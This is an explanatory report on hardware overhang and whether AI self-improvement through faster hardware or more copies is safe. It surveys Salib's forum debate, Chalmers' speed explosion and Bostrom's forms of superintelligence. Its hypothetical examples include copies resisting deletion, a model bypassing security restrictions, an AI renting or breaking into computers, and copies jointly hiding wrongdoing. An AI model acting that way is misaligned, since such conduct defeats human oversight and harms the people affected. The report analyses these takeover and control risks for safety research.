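# Hardware overhang and whether running an AI faster or in more copies is a safety-relevant form of self-improvement

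## What it means to run an AI faster or in more copies

Running an AI model faster, or in more copies at once, lets it do more work without changing what it has learned. Companies routinely do this to serve more customers. An AI system able to rent computers, or to rewrite the code it runs on, could in principle do the same for itself. That would be a form of self-improvement, the process by which an AI makes itself or its successors more capable. Writers on AI safety disagree about how much this form matters. That depends partly on how many suitable chips already exist when a very capable system first appears. A large existing stock is called hardware overhang.

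Most of the discussion now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Such a model is a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The architecture is the design of the calculation, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. Training sets the weights by repeatedly giving the network text or tasks, comparing its output with a target or a score, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and afterwards the weights normally stay fixed.

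Running a finished model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random and adds it to the text. Each step needs the token from the previous one, so step 500 cannot begin until step 499 has finished. Two runs on the same question can produce different answers because the draws differ, but the weights and architecture determine the probabilities.

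### Getting more out of a trained model

Suppose a chemist asks a model why a battery electrolyte breaks down above 60 °C, and the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. At 50 tokens a second, that takes a little under seven minutes. *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), an overview of how companies deploy these models, estimates that most commercial services generate 50 to 200 tokens a second, and that even 10 a second is faster than most people read.

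If the provider moved the model to faster processors, the chemist would get the same chain of reasoning, with the same odds at every step, but sooner. This gain in serial speed is hard to achieve. In *Inference economics of language models*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2025) built a theoretical model of serving costs and compared it with the speeds of commercial providers. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, he calculated top speeds of 105, 132 and 152 tokens a second on three successive generations of Nvidia chips. The number of chips needed to reach the top speed changed more, falling from 102 to 24.

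More processors make it possible to run copies of an AI in parallel, all with the same weights. A hundred copies can answer questions from a hundred chemists, or they can all work on one chemist's question. That chemist can then compare the hundred answers, which differ because each copy samples different tokens, or give each copy a different candidate explanation to examine. No number of copies can finish a single chain of 20,000 steps in a hundredth of the time if each step depends on the one before.

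The chemist could also let the model reason for 200,000 tokens instead of 20,000. This may improve the answer itself, because the model has room to try an explanation, find a flaw in it and start again. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, distinguished the speed of an AI's performance from its level and noted that hardware can raise both. His example of a higher level was a larger network trained on more data. Longer reasoning makes the distinction less clear, because it can raise the level without changing the model's weights.

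Function-preserving optimisation changes the code to make the model cheaper or faster to run, and aims to leave its outputs, or their probabilities, unchanged. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them all in one pass, and the software applies a rule to keep or reject them. Suppose the small model gives the word "solvent" a probability of 60% and the large model gives it 30%. The software keeps the word half the times the small model proposes it, which reduces its frequency to the large model's 30%. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model considered less likely than the large model did. The user may not see the same words as in an earlier run, but each possible answer is exactly as likely as before. Erdil calculates that with a small model whose drafts are accepted 80% of the time, Meta's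 Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens a second at about the same cost.

Approximate optimisation gives up that exactness. The most common kind, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits, so the chip has less data to read. Erdil calculates that storing the weights of Llama 3 70B in 4 bits instead of 16 raises its speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second and cuts the cost by two thirds. Because rounding changes the weights slightly, the chemist will occasionally get a different answer, though usually an equally good one.

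Retraining goes further because it changes the weights. If the provider trains the model on a thousand battery papers, its answers on subjects far from batteries may change too, since the model uses the same weights for every question. A new architecture generally can't use the old weights, so the engineers have to train a new model from scratch. The chemist may well get a better answer, but it comes from a different model, and tests of the old one are weak evidence about how the new one behaves.

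The word "copies" can obscure this difference in the literature on AI progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI systems that improve AI software could set off rapidly accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. The researcher Tom Davidson measures such progress by saying that software has doubled when the same computing power can run twice as many copies. A new architecture or a better training method can produce that doubling, as can more efficient code, so the additional copies need not be copies of the same model.

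### Many users slowly or a few users quickly

A provider with a fixed number of chips has to choose between speed for each user and the number of users. The reason lies mostly in memory. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, and for a single request the reading takes far longer. Erdil starts from the simplest case, one chip that holds the whole model:

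time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the bytes the chip can read per second, b the number of requests it handles together, and C the arithmetic operations it can do per second. The first term is reading time and the second is arithmetic time. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

Put in Llama 3 70B at one byte per weight, on an Nvidia H100 chip at its theoretical peak. Reading 70 billion bytes at 3.3 trillion bytes a second takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one request takes 0.07 milliseconds. The chip can therefore serve about 300 requests from one reading of the weights before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and each of the 300 users sees the same 47 tokens a second that a lone user would. (This ignores the memory that each conversation needs for itself, which in practice lowers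 the number.)

To go beyond 47 tokens a second, a provider has to spread the weights over several chips, so that each reads only a share. The chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer. Each exchange takes some microseconds even if it carries very little data, and this delay grows with the number of chips, so beyond a certain number, adding another chip slows the answer down. Processing requests together in a large batch lengthens the exchanges further. A provider who wants the highest speed therefore has to use a small batch, which leaves most of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle.

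Erdil estimates speeds and costs for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available weights. A single request with 14 H100s to itself runs at 215 tokens a second. A commercially sensible arrangement runs 247 requests together on 54 chips, at 116 tokens a second each. The chemist would get an answer in about a minute and a half alone on 14 chips, or just under three minutes in the batch, but each chip in the batch produces about 35 times as much text. At Erdil's assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, a million tokens cost $1.10 in the batch and roughly $36 alone.

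A given stock of chips can run a few fast copies of an AI or many slower ones. The slower copies produce far more in total, provided the work can be divided among them.

### Hardware overhang

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. Many such systems would then probably exist as soon as the first one does. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI remains rare for a time. If the chemist's model were the first of its kind, an overhang would let every laboratory that wanted a copy have one within weeks, whereas without an overhang laboratories would have to wait their turn for a few copies.

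Not everyone uses the words this way. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Zach Stein-Perlman reported that researchers used the term in several senses and that friends he asked gave different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this sense was useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim is meaningless unless one specifies the methods. He suggested using the term for how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but preferred that people avoid it or define it each time. Readers who replied added more senses. One distinguished between overhangs before and after the first human-level system. There is an overhang beforehand if a new algorithm could reach human level with less compute than the largest affordable training run, and afterwards if the system could find much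 more efficient designs for itself.

There can be an overhang in one of these senses but not another. For example, a company might have the money to make its next training run ten times larger, but end up with a model so expensive to run that it can operate only a few copies at once. The rest of this report uses "hardware overhang" in AI Impacts' sense and "training-compute overhang" to mean room to enlarge the largest training runs quickly.

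The idea predates the dispute over its name. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI might advance. In *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from that time, Yudkowsky wrote that "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory" that getting AI right could bring a sudden jump. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg developed the idea into an argument about timing in a conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, where "singularity" means runaway growth in machine intelligence.

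In a summary on his blog, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg argues that if hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system will need about the largest machine its makers can afford. That will leave little hardware for further copies, and growth will have to wait for more chips. If missing insights are the bottleneck, chips will keep improving while researchers search, and by the time someone finds the insight there will be enough hardware for many copies at once, or for faster or bigger versions. He concludes that an early arrival should be fairly gradual and a late one abrupt.

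The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the term "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to support the case for a fast takeoff. A participant in an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 6*, objected that an overhang can happen only once and has probably already been used up. That holds for idle chips, which owners can put to work only once. But large models also create spare capacity with every generation, because training a model takes vastly more computing than running a single copy. When training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies.

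Companies then decide how many of those chips to use for running copies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how frontier companies divide their computing among training, experiments, internal use and outside customers. A rise in internal use relative to customer use could indicate that AI systems are doing more of the companies' own research.

### A change in goals and a change in power

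People who ask whether it is safe to run an AI faster often confuse two questions. One is whether running it faster changes what it pursues. This is a question about alignment, the match between what an AI pursues and what people want it to pursue. The other is whether running it faster changes how much harm or good it can do.

Suppose the chemist's model learned in training to produce explanations that chemists find convincing, which are usually but not always the true ones. Researchers call this flaw goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system has learned to pursue something that accompanied the intended goal in training but is distinct from it. Moving the model to faster chips doesn't change the flaw. A single copy would occasionally mislead one chemist, and a colleague might catch the mistake, but ten thousand copies running day and night could fill a field with plausible wrong explanations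 before anyone had repeated the experiments. If the model didn't have the flaw, that many copies would do an enormous amount of useful chemistry.

Goals can also change while power stays the same. A little retraining could make the model favour one supplier's electrolytes without making it better at chemistry. A new architecture may well change both at once. A proof that a speed-up leaves all the model's output probabilities unchanged would therefore be good evidence that its goals are the same, but not that its power is. Even the evidence about goals would be incomplete, because a model that reasons for much longer, or reads messages from thousands of its own copies, may meet situations unlike any in its training.

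Some writers, including the legal scholar Peter Salib, hold that running faster or in more copies is the safe kind of self-improvement, because it raises no new alignment problem and is easier to verify than a new design. Others hold that speed and numbers are dangerous in themselves, since an AI no smarter than a person could act faster than the people overseeing it or outnumber them. Bostrom counts both as routes to superintelligence. A third group expects bottlenecks to keep the gains small. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that adding researchers speeds up research only to the extent that the work can be split into separate tasks and the results combined.

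## The case that faster and wider running is the safe kind of self-improvement

Most accounts of how people could lose control of AI involve an AI improving itself. The reasoning is that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so an AI that could improve itself would do so, and the improved version would do it again. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that most AIs would have good reason not to improve themselves. Before publishing the full paper with Lawfare, he posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Readers there objected that he had overlooked the easiest improvements, which are running faster and running more copies. In the exchange that followed, they laid out much of the case for treating these as safe.

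Salib describes AIs as fearing and wanting things, but he notes that readers can take these words as metaphors. His argument assumes only that AIs pursue goals and can carry out complicated plans.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

The argument uses three premises from the standard case that AI endangers people: a highly capable system can pursue any goal, it will usually serve that goal better by staying in operation and gathering resources, and alignment is hard. These premises apply no matter who builds the system, so an AI that builds a system more capable than itself runs the same risk as a person who does.

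Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The steel collector starts to dismantle the computers the first AI runs on. The first AI tries to disable the steel collector but fails, because the steel collector is stronger and has its own reasons to keep running.

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017) argues that the story of an AI turning the whole world into paper clips assumes a control problem that people cannot solve but the AI can. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, developed the idea into a formal economic model. Salib objects that the model makes two strong assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only by building narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it cannot solve alignment.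 He tries to do without both. A short forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, goes further and concludes that a misaligned AI could not suddenly become far more capable unless it could solve alignment itself.

Unlike a person, an AI could give its successor its own objective function, the formula its engineers wrote to score it during training, but the two could still have conflicting goals. If the formula gives each AI credit only for the clips it makes itself, they will compete for the same metal. Even if they shared a single score, the successor might learn a different goal from it, which is goal misgeneralisation. An AI that earned its score by bending wire may have come to pursue bending, while its successor may discover that casting is quicker and come to pursue casting. The successor is an improvement by that score, but it will use up metal that the first AI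 would have bent.

Salib points to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an AI in a virtual world for opening chests. Each chest needed a key, and keys were scarce. When the researchers moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before it opened the last chest. It had learned to value the keys. In a large network, such a goal is spread across billions of weights, and nobody knows how to identify it from them. An AI would have as much trouble as a person in writing the AI's real goals into a new design.

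Whether an AI would act on any of this depends on what it can do and when. Salib considers three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved version might work against its goals, and aligning an improved version with those goals. These abilities could appear in six different orders, and he makes a first estimate of how dangerous each order would be to people.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger |
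|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Holds back until it has both other abilities | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
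| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks that by far the most likely order is for an AI to see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last. To improve itself on purpose, it must know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue different ones more effectively, which is enough to see the risk. Improving itself also requires machine-learning research beyond the state of the art. Alignment should take longer still, because most ways of building a capable system produce a misaligned one, and a researcher looking for a safe way will come across many unsafe ones first. Human abilities follow the same order. Almost anyone can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, also fit the pattern, since it could explain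 the risk but did not yet seem very good at machine-learning research.

The high estimates in the table also worry him less than one might expect. In three of the orders, alignment arrives before self-improvement. If alignment were likely to come first, it would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too.

Salib therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability will stop improving themselves for a while, at least if they get to choose. He said on Lawfare's podcast that when AIs see the risk first, the danger of runaway self-improvement is "somewhat lower" than people usually think.

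The prediction covers only an AI that decides for itself. A narrow system that engineers use to improve other systems may have no concept of its own goals, so nothing would deter it, and Salib calls attempts to build one a serious danger. Seeing a risk is also not always enough to deter anyone, since the companies building AI understand the arguments and carry on, partly because each expects its rivals to. Salib replies that AIs could restrain one another more easily than companies can, for example by showing each other their code. That is possible, but each would have to understand the other's code, which he admits may be a hard problem.

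### What changes when the weights stay the same

In all these examples the danger comes from training, because the paper clip AI trains a new system or retrains itself, and the result may learn the wrong thing. One reader of the post replied that running faster and on more processors hardly raises an alignment problem. This reader also thought an AI could well find simple improvements to its algorithms and prove them safe for its own utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how much the AI prefers them. Another reader, commenting on Salib's post, listed other routes that don't put a successor in charge, such as building better processors and training narrow systems as tools. That reader expected an AI to find enough of these routes to get well above human level.

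Salib's own account of goals strengthens this reply. He argues that an AI cannot transfer its learned goals to a new design because it cannot find them among its weights. But it can copy all its weights without finding the goals, and the copy will have whatever goals the original has, including any the original does not know about. Salib accepts that exact copies would have identical goals.

Engineers can also compare a copied or sped-up model with the original. If they move the chemist's model to faster chips, any change in the probabilities of its answers is an error, and they can test for it. If they retrain the model instead and its explanation of the battery electrolyte changes, they cannot easily tell whether it has learned some chemistry or begun to pursue a different goal.

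The comparison also fixes a weakness in the reader's suggestion about proofs. A neural network has no written utility function, so an AI of this kind has no formal statement of its goals to use in a proof. It could still try to prove that its new code computes the same outputs as the old code. For example, a mathematician can prove that a faster method of multiplying matrices gives the right product without knowing the goals of any network that uses it.

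The AI can also speed up gradually, doubling its speed and checking the result before doubling it again. Ten doublings would make it about a thousand times faster, and it could undo any of them by going back to the old chips. A commenter on Salib's post suggested a similar approach to all self-improvement, with small changes and regular backups. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to go back to its earlier version. That is a serious problem after retraining, but after a speed-up it arises only if the speed itself has changed the goals, and the original can protect itself by keeping control of the new computers during the trial. This protection weakens as the speed-ups add up, because for every minute the original spends watching, a copy running twice as fast has two minutes to think, and a copy running a thousand times as fast has almost 17 hours.

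In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) predicted that AIs would prefer gradual changes to radical ones. He divides self-improvement into levels, from hardware through learning and code to goals. Hardware covers faster serial computation, more machines, specialised chips and new kinds of electronic component. His account of testing suggests why an AI might start with hardware. Showing that a new version of a chess program is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games against the old version, and the number of tests needed to find hidden faults grows exponentially with a system's complexity. Moving a model to faster chips does not make the model more complex.

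Turchin also argues that modest gains could add up to a mild form of superintelligence, even if the AI never got better at improving itself. He counts about 30 kinds of improvement, each with diminishing returns, but thinks their effects could multiply. If each kind gave only a 10% gain and the gains multiplied, the total would be about seventeenfold. It is a conjecture that the gains would combine this way. Some of the 30 kinds also change what the AI has learned, so an AI could not assume that all of them are safe.

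Early gains might also make later ones safer. A commenter on Salib's post imagined being an upload, a human mind running on a computer. The commenter would be fairly comfortable with faster processors, more memory and a better network connection, but would hesitate to alter the core algorithms of thought. But the experience and ability gained from the safe upgrades might let the upload prove that a deeper change was safe.

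*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* applies a similar idea to people and their AIs. The post suggests that developers will probably be able to run hundreds of thousands of models weaker than people, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster, before anyone builds a broadly superhuman one. Those models might make rapid progress on alignment in the meantime. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, each step is a simulation of a single trusted researcher. A simulation that can work for three months runs many copies of itself, which together produce what a six-month simulation would. Each generation has to make sure the next isn't merely pretending to share its aims.

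In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is deeply sceptical of chains like this, where one system aligns the next. He expects flaws to be passed on and grow, as in a game of telephone. Copying an AI avoids this problem because the weights don't change. The problem begins when the AI uses its extra time to design something new. More time lets it run more tests, which helps if checking is the bottleneck. But if nobody has a test that reveals a changed goal, a thousand copies are not much better off than one, unless they can invent such a test.

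### Rival copies, large groups and very fast minds

Salib considered copies and faster hardware before his readers raised them. His main worry about copies is that an AI's goals may refer to the AI itself. Suppose the paper clip AI pursues "the metal that I bend". An exact copy has the same goal, but its "I" refers to the copy, so the two compete for the same metal. Salib expects goals like this to be the default, because training normally rewards a system for what it does itself. Rewarding it whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would teach it very little.

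Rewarding a system for its own actions may not give it a goal about itself. A system rewarded for bending metal could just as well learn to pursue bent metal, whoever bends it. Training a large model often involves running many copies at once and using all their scores to update one shared set of weights, so a learned "I" might refer to the model as a whole. But an AI that cannot read its own goals could not rule out rivalry with its copies, which gives it some reason to be careful.

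Even so, a rival copy is a smaller threat than a smarter successor, because it is only as capable as the original, which starts out in control of the computers. Salib also argues that AIs will cooperate more easily than people do, partly because an exact copy can infer what the other plans to do. Two copies that want the same metal might then agree to divide it. However, Turchin suggests that an AI might measure its progress by making two copies compete, as AlphaZero's developers did when they trained it to play games against itself. He warns that the contest might spread into the outside world if the copies were powerful enough.

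A commenter on Salib's post proposed that an AI could use short-lived copies of itself to look for a more permanent solution to alignment. The AI would delete each copy after a brief period or at the end of its task, and no copy could make further copies, so the copies' goals would have little time to drift from the original's. The commenter granted that some risk remained, but thought an AI would probably accept it if it had competitors or if people might discover it and shut it down.

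If the copies' goal is better batteries, deleting one doesn't set back that goal, provided another copy finishes the work. But a copy whose goal is to bend metal itself has a reason to resist, because deletion would end its chances of bending any more. The original would have to enforce the rule against an equal that has this reason to resist, which is the case that worries Salib. Short lives also limit what a copy can learn. If the copies leave notes for those that follow, mistakes can build up in the notes even though every copy starts from the same weights.

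Large groups of copies could also cause problems without having selfish goals. Salib observes that corporations and governments often act in ways that diverge from the goals of the people in them, and he suggests that millions of copies might do the same. A commenter on *Could we automate AI alignment research?* argues that someone could safely run one AI researcher of roughly human ability at human speed without understanding how it works. But the commenter argues that many of them running at many times that speed would form one huge system, and things that hardly matter in a single researcher could send the whole system off course.

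The comparison with companies is loose, since employees want different things and exact copies might not. Neither writer gives a mechanism, so observations of actual groups of AI agents would be better evidence. But the point exposes a gap in the case for copying, because comparing one copy with the original will not reveal a fault that appears only among a million copies. An AI could add copies gradually and watch the group, which would help if trouble built up slowly enough to notice. In a footnote, Salib himself warns that people who ran millions of human-level AIs and let them coordinate freely might in effect create a superintelligence.

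He is less worried about an AI that makes no copies and improves its own hardware. It would have to carry out many complicated actions in the world, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, which would give people a better chance to find out and stop it. This argument reassures people more than it deters the AI, and its strength depends on how much hardware already exists. In a hardware overhang, the AI could rent suitable chips or break into the computers that contain them. Making its code more efficient would require no new chips. Renting would leave bills and records, but these might not stand out from those of other customers.

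That leaves the possibility that speed itself changes what a mind pursues. Salib borrows an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, called a whole-brain emulation. An emulation running at very high speed would find physical objects hard to deal with because they moved so slowly. It would choose different ways of solving problems, and it would give up different opportunities when it spent time on something. Salib suggests that a sped-up AI might likewise develop new priorities that conflicted with its old ones. The forum post adds a simpler case, in which an AI has come to care about how it manages its computing resources, and running faster might directly conflict with that goal.

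At a thousand times normal speed, an answer that arrives the next day takes almost three years of the emulation's own time. Anyone who waited that long between messages would probably change, because people learn from whatever they do while they wait. This applies less to a language model with fixed weights, since speed alone doesn't change how it answers a self-contained problem. Speed matters more when the model acts in the world, because less happens between its steps, or when it works from notes that grow as it runs. Behaviour can also change without goals changing. The emulation might write to people instead of telephoning them, for the same purposes as before. The example is therefore a good reason to expect different behaviour at very high speed, but a weaker reason to expect different goals, mainly in systems that keep learning.

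Salib claims little more than this. He calls faster hardware "a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement". In the comments under his post, he agreed that a small increase in processor speed was less likely to change an AI's goals, though a big one might. He suggested that "self-improvement" in his argument should probably mean changes that could plausibly alter a model's goals in unplanned ways.

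This definition makes the thesis easier to defend by narrowing it to the claim that AIs will avoid improvements that endanger their goals. Nothing stops them from making other improvements. In another reply, Salib said the safer improvements seemed less likely to transform an AI's abilities, though he allowed that he might be missing something. He did not estimate how much they could increase those abilities, and his own warning about millions of coordinating copies suggests the increase could be large.

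### Safe for the AI and safe for people

Salib's optimism depends on people and AIs of similar ability working on alignment at the same time while the AIs hold back, which gives people a fair chance of solving it first. If the AIs can safely run faster or in more copies, they could get more of this work done than people can. An AI could have a thousand copies work on aligning a successor with its own goals. Once they succeeded, Salib's reason for it to hold back would no longer apply. People could also run a thousand copies to work on aligning AI with human goals, but they would first need reason to trust those copies to work on it honestly.

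The reader who raised the matter of extra processors had first objected that an AI that solves alignment well enough to improve itself without fear has solved it only for its own goals, which may be nothing like what people want. The same holds for a speed-up. If the AI can show that its goals will survive the change, the change is safe for the AI, but whether it is safe for people depends on what those goals are. For example, a chemist's model whose goals favored convincing explanations over true ones would still have those goals when run faster.

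The reader also thought that Salib's barrier would hold back the wrong systems. An AI that wanted only paper clips could easily check that its successor wanted them too, whereas an AI that cared about everything people value would have far more to check and have to be more cautious. Another reader doubted that a goal with a thousand parts would be much harder to pass on than one with a hundred. This dispute hardly matters for copies and speed-ups, because the AI can compare outputs without examining its goals. The barrier therefore doesn't hold back either a well-intentioned AI with complicated goals or a badly misaligned one.

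People deciding whether to let a model run faster or in more copies therefore need evidence about the original model, which a proof that the new version matches it cannot provide.

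## The case that speed and numbers are dangerous in themselves

Nobody can yet show that a large model has no flaws, so anyone who copies it or speeds it up has to assume that it has some. A flaw that is acceptable in one slow system may not be acceptable in a million fast ones. Suppose that once in every million tasks, a model bypasses a security restriction that is stopping it from finishing the job. One copy doing 100 tasks a day would do this about once in 27 years. A million copies with the same weights, each working at that rate, would do it 100 times a day.

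The useful work grows by the same factor. If every incident is small and fixable, the ratio of good to harm stays the same. That ratio changes when the number of people checking the work doesn't grow with the number of copies, or when one incident can do permanent damage. If one incident in a thousand were irreversible, the single copy would take about 27,000 years to cause one, while the million copies would take ten days.

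So far the argument is only that speed and numbers multiply the work an AI can do. Writers who worry most about them add that both could grow very suddenly, and that a large, fast group of AIs could build something more capable than its members.

### The speed explosion

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described how machines that design computers might speed themselves up. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, presents the argument in a few steps. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years, with human engineers doing the design work. AIs as able as those engineers then take over, and each doubling still costs two years of a designer's own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years of design work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes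 six months, and the next one three:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs run 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start. About a day and a half of the four years remains, and the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours of it.

These designers never become more intelligent, so Chalmers separates the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, though they would work well together. If every design cycle also made the machines 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within the four years. Physical law rules that out, but Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, so the process could continue well beyond human levels before it stopped.

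The argument leaves out the time needed to make and install the chips. If each generation took three months, the doublings could happen at most four times a year, however fast the designers thought. Four doublings would still be a sixteenfold gain every year.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asks whether a society of minds living inside a computer would notice if the computer sped up. The minds and their surroundings would speed up together, so a day would feel as long to them as it did before. They could detect the change only by looking at something outside the computer that had kept its old pace.

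Hutter's puzzle shows that an AI's speed is dangerous only when others are slower. If a security team takes an hour to answer an alarm, an intruder who thinks 10,000 times faster has the equivalent of more than a year to think. Defensive software that ran just as fast would remove most of that advantage. But people would still read and hold meetings at human speed, so the intruder would keep its advantage wherever a decision has to wait for them.

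### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed a human one, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, from the book's online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it grows when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The summary compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

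Bostrom's simplest example of speed is an emulated human brain on fast hardware. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces his figures. At 10,000 times normal speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost still. If a friend dropped a teacup, Bostrom writes, the emulation running at 10,000 times normal speed could watch it fall for several hours. (A fall of one metre takes a little under half a second, so 75 minutes is closer.)

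The factor of 10,000 also appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If imitating one neuron firing took a thousand switches, an AI could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The supplement uses the thousand switches as an illustration and does not claim that real systems will need that many.

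The speed of current language models depends more on the time spent reading weights from memory than on how quickly transistors switch. A model can read a long document within seconds because it processes many of the words at once, but it writes one token at a time, at tens or hundreds a second. That is many times faster than a person types, but far less than 10,000 times faster than a person thinks through a hard problem.

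A hardware overhang directly supplies the collective form, because the owner of spare chips can load the same weights onto them and have more copies working the same day. It adds much less speed, because spreading one copy over more chips soon stops helping. It does not directly improve quality, since a thousand copies have all learned the same things, although each may give better answers if extra computing power lets it reason for longer.

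Numbers may be enough for a task that a group can share, but they are a poor substitute for speed on other tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would. Groups also spend more effort on communication. They bring a variety of knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

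Bostrom says that the three forms differ in their direct reach, the tasks each can do itself, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. A collective of AI researchers could design a faster mind or a better one. If he is right, an overhang that supplies only copies may lead to quality too, after a delay that depends on how much the copies could achieve in AI research.

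### Copies that share a goal

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, say that either recursive self-improvement or a hardware overhang, which they call a computing overhang, could make the transfer of control from people to machines sudden. With an overhang, copies of an AI could spread across the spare chips until AIs outnumbered people, and each AI might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

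In their account, the danger begins with AIs whose goals differ from people's, because an AI with almost any goal has a use for resources that people need. Speed and numbers don't make the AIs hostile, but the overhang determines how much time people have to discover the difference in goals and how strong the AIs are when they do.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had explained in 2012, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, why such a population might be more effective than an equal number of people. A set of copies or near-copies, which they call a copy clan, avoids many of the coordination problems that hold human groups back if its members share the same goals. A clan whose income rose a hundredfold could also rent enough chips to work a hundred times as many hours, which a person with the same raise could not do, as long as the clan's work divided into parallel tasks. It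 could then put the proceeds into developing better AI.

This depends on the copies having goals they can share, and copies whose goals refer to themselves might become rivals, as Salib fears. If their goals agree, the clan also lacks a safeguard that human organisations have. A large fraud needs many employees to keep quiet, and sooner or later one of them may talk. Ten thousand copies of a model are likely to judge the same situation in much the same way, so if one is willing to hide something, most of the others probably are too. Likewise, nearly all copies of a trustworthy model would refuse, so copying makes it much more important that the original is sound.

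### AI researchers that make AI cheaper to run

Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff also considered a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers. Later writers have developed this idea further than the speed explosion, partly because it need not wait for factories, since better code can run on existing chips as soon as someone has written and tested it. Yudkowsky, announcing a paper on the subject in *New report*, identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI gains by using its present thinking to produce faster computers or better algorithms.

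Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 study for Forethought, explain the feedback loop with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough progress to halve the computing power needed to run an AI. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. But the easiest discoveries have already been made, so the next halving might take six papers and the one after that 18. Two AIs would need three months to write six papers, and four AIs would need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce would keep doubling, but each doubling would take longer than the last. If each halving instead took only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the two AIs would write the three papers needed for the second halving in a month and a half, and all later doublings would fit into the first eight months.

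A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* uses research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, as an example of how discoveries get harder. In the first experiment, which led to a Nobel Prize, physicists placed a piece of graphene on a surface, attached a few wires and measured its electrical behaviour at low temperature. By the time of the comment, a publishable result required stacking several perfect sheets of different materials, placing wires at exact points and destroying the surface underneath, all without leaving a wrinkle. The commenter had done some of the simple experiments and could not do them again.

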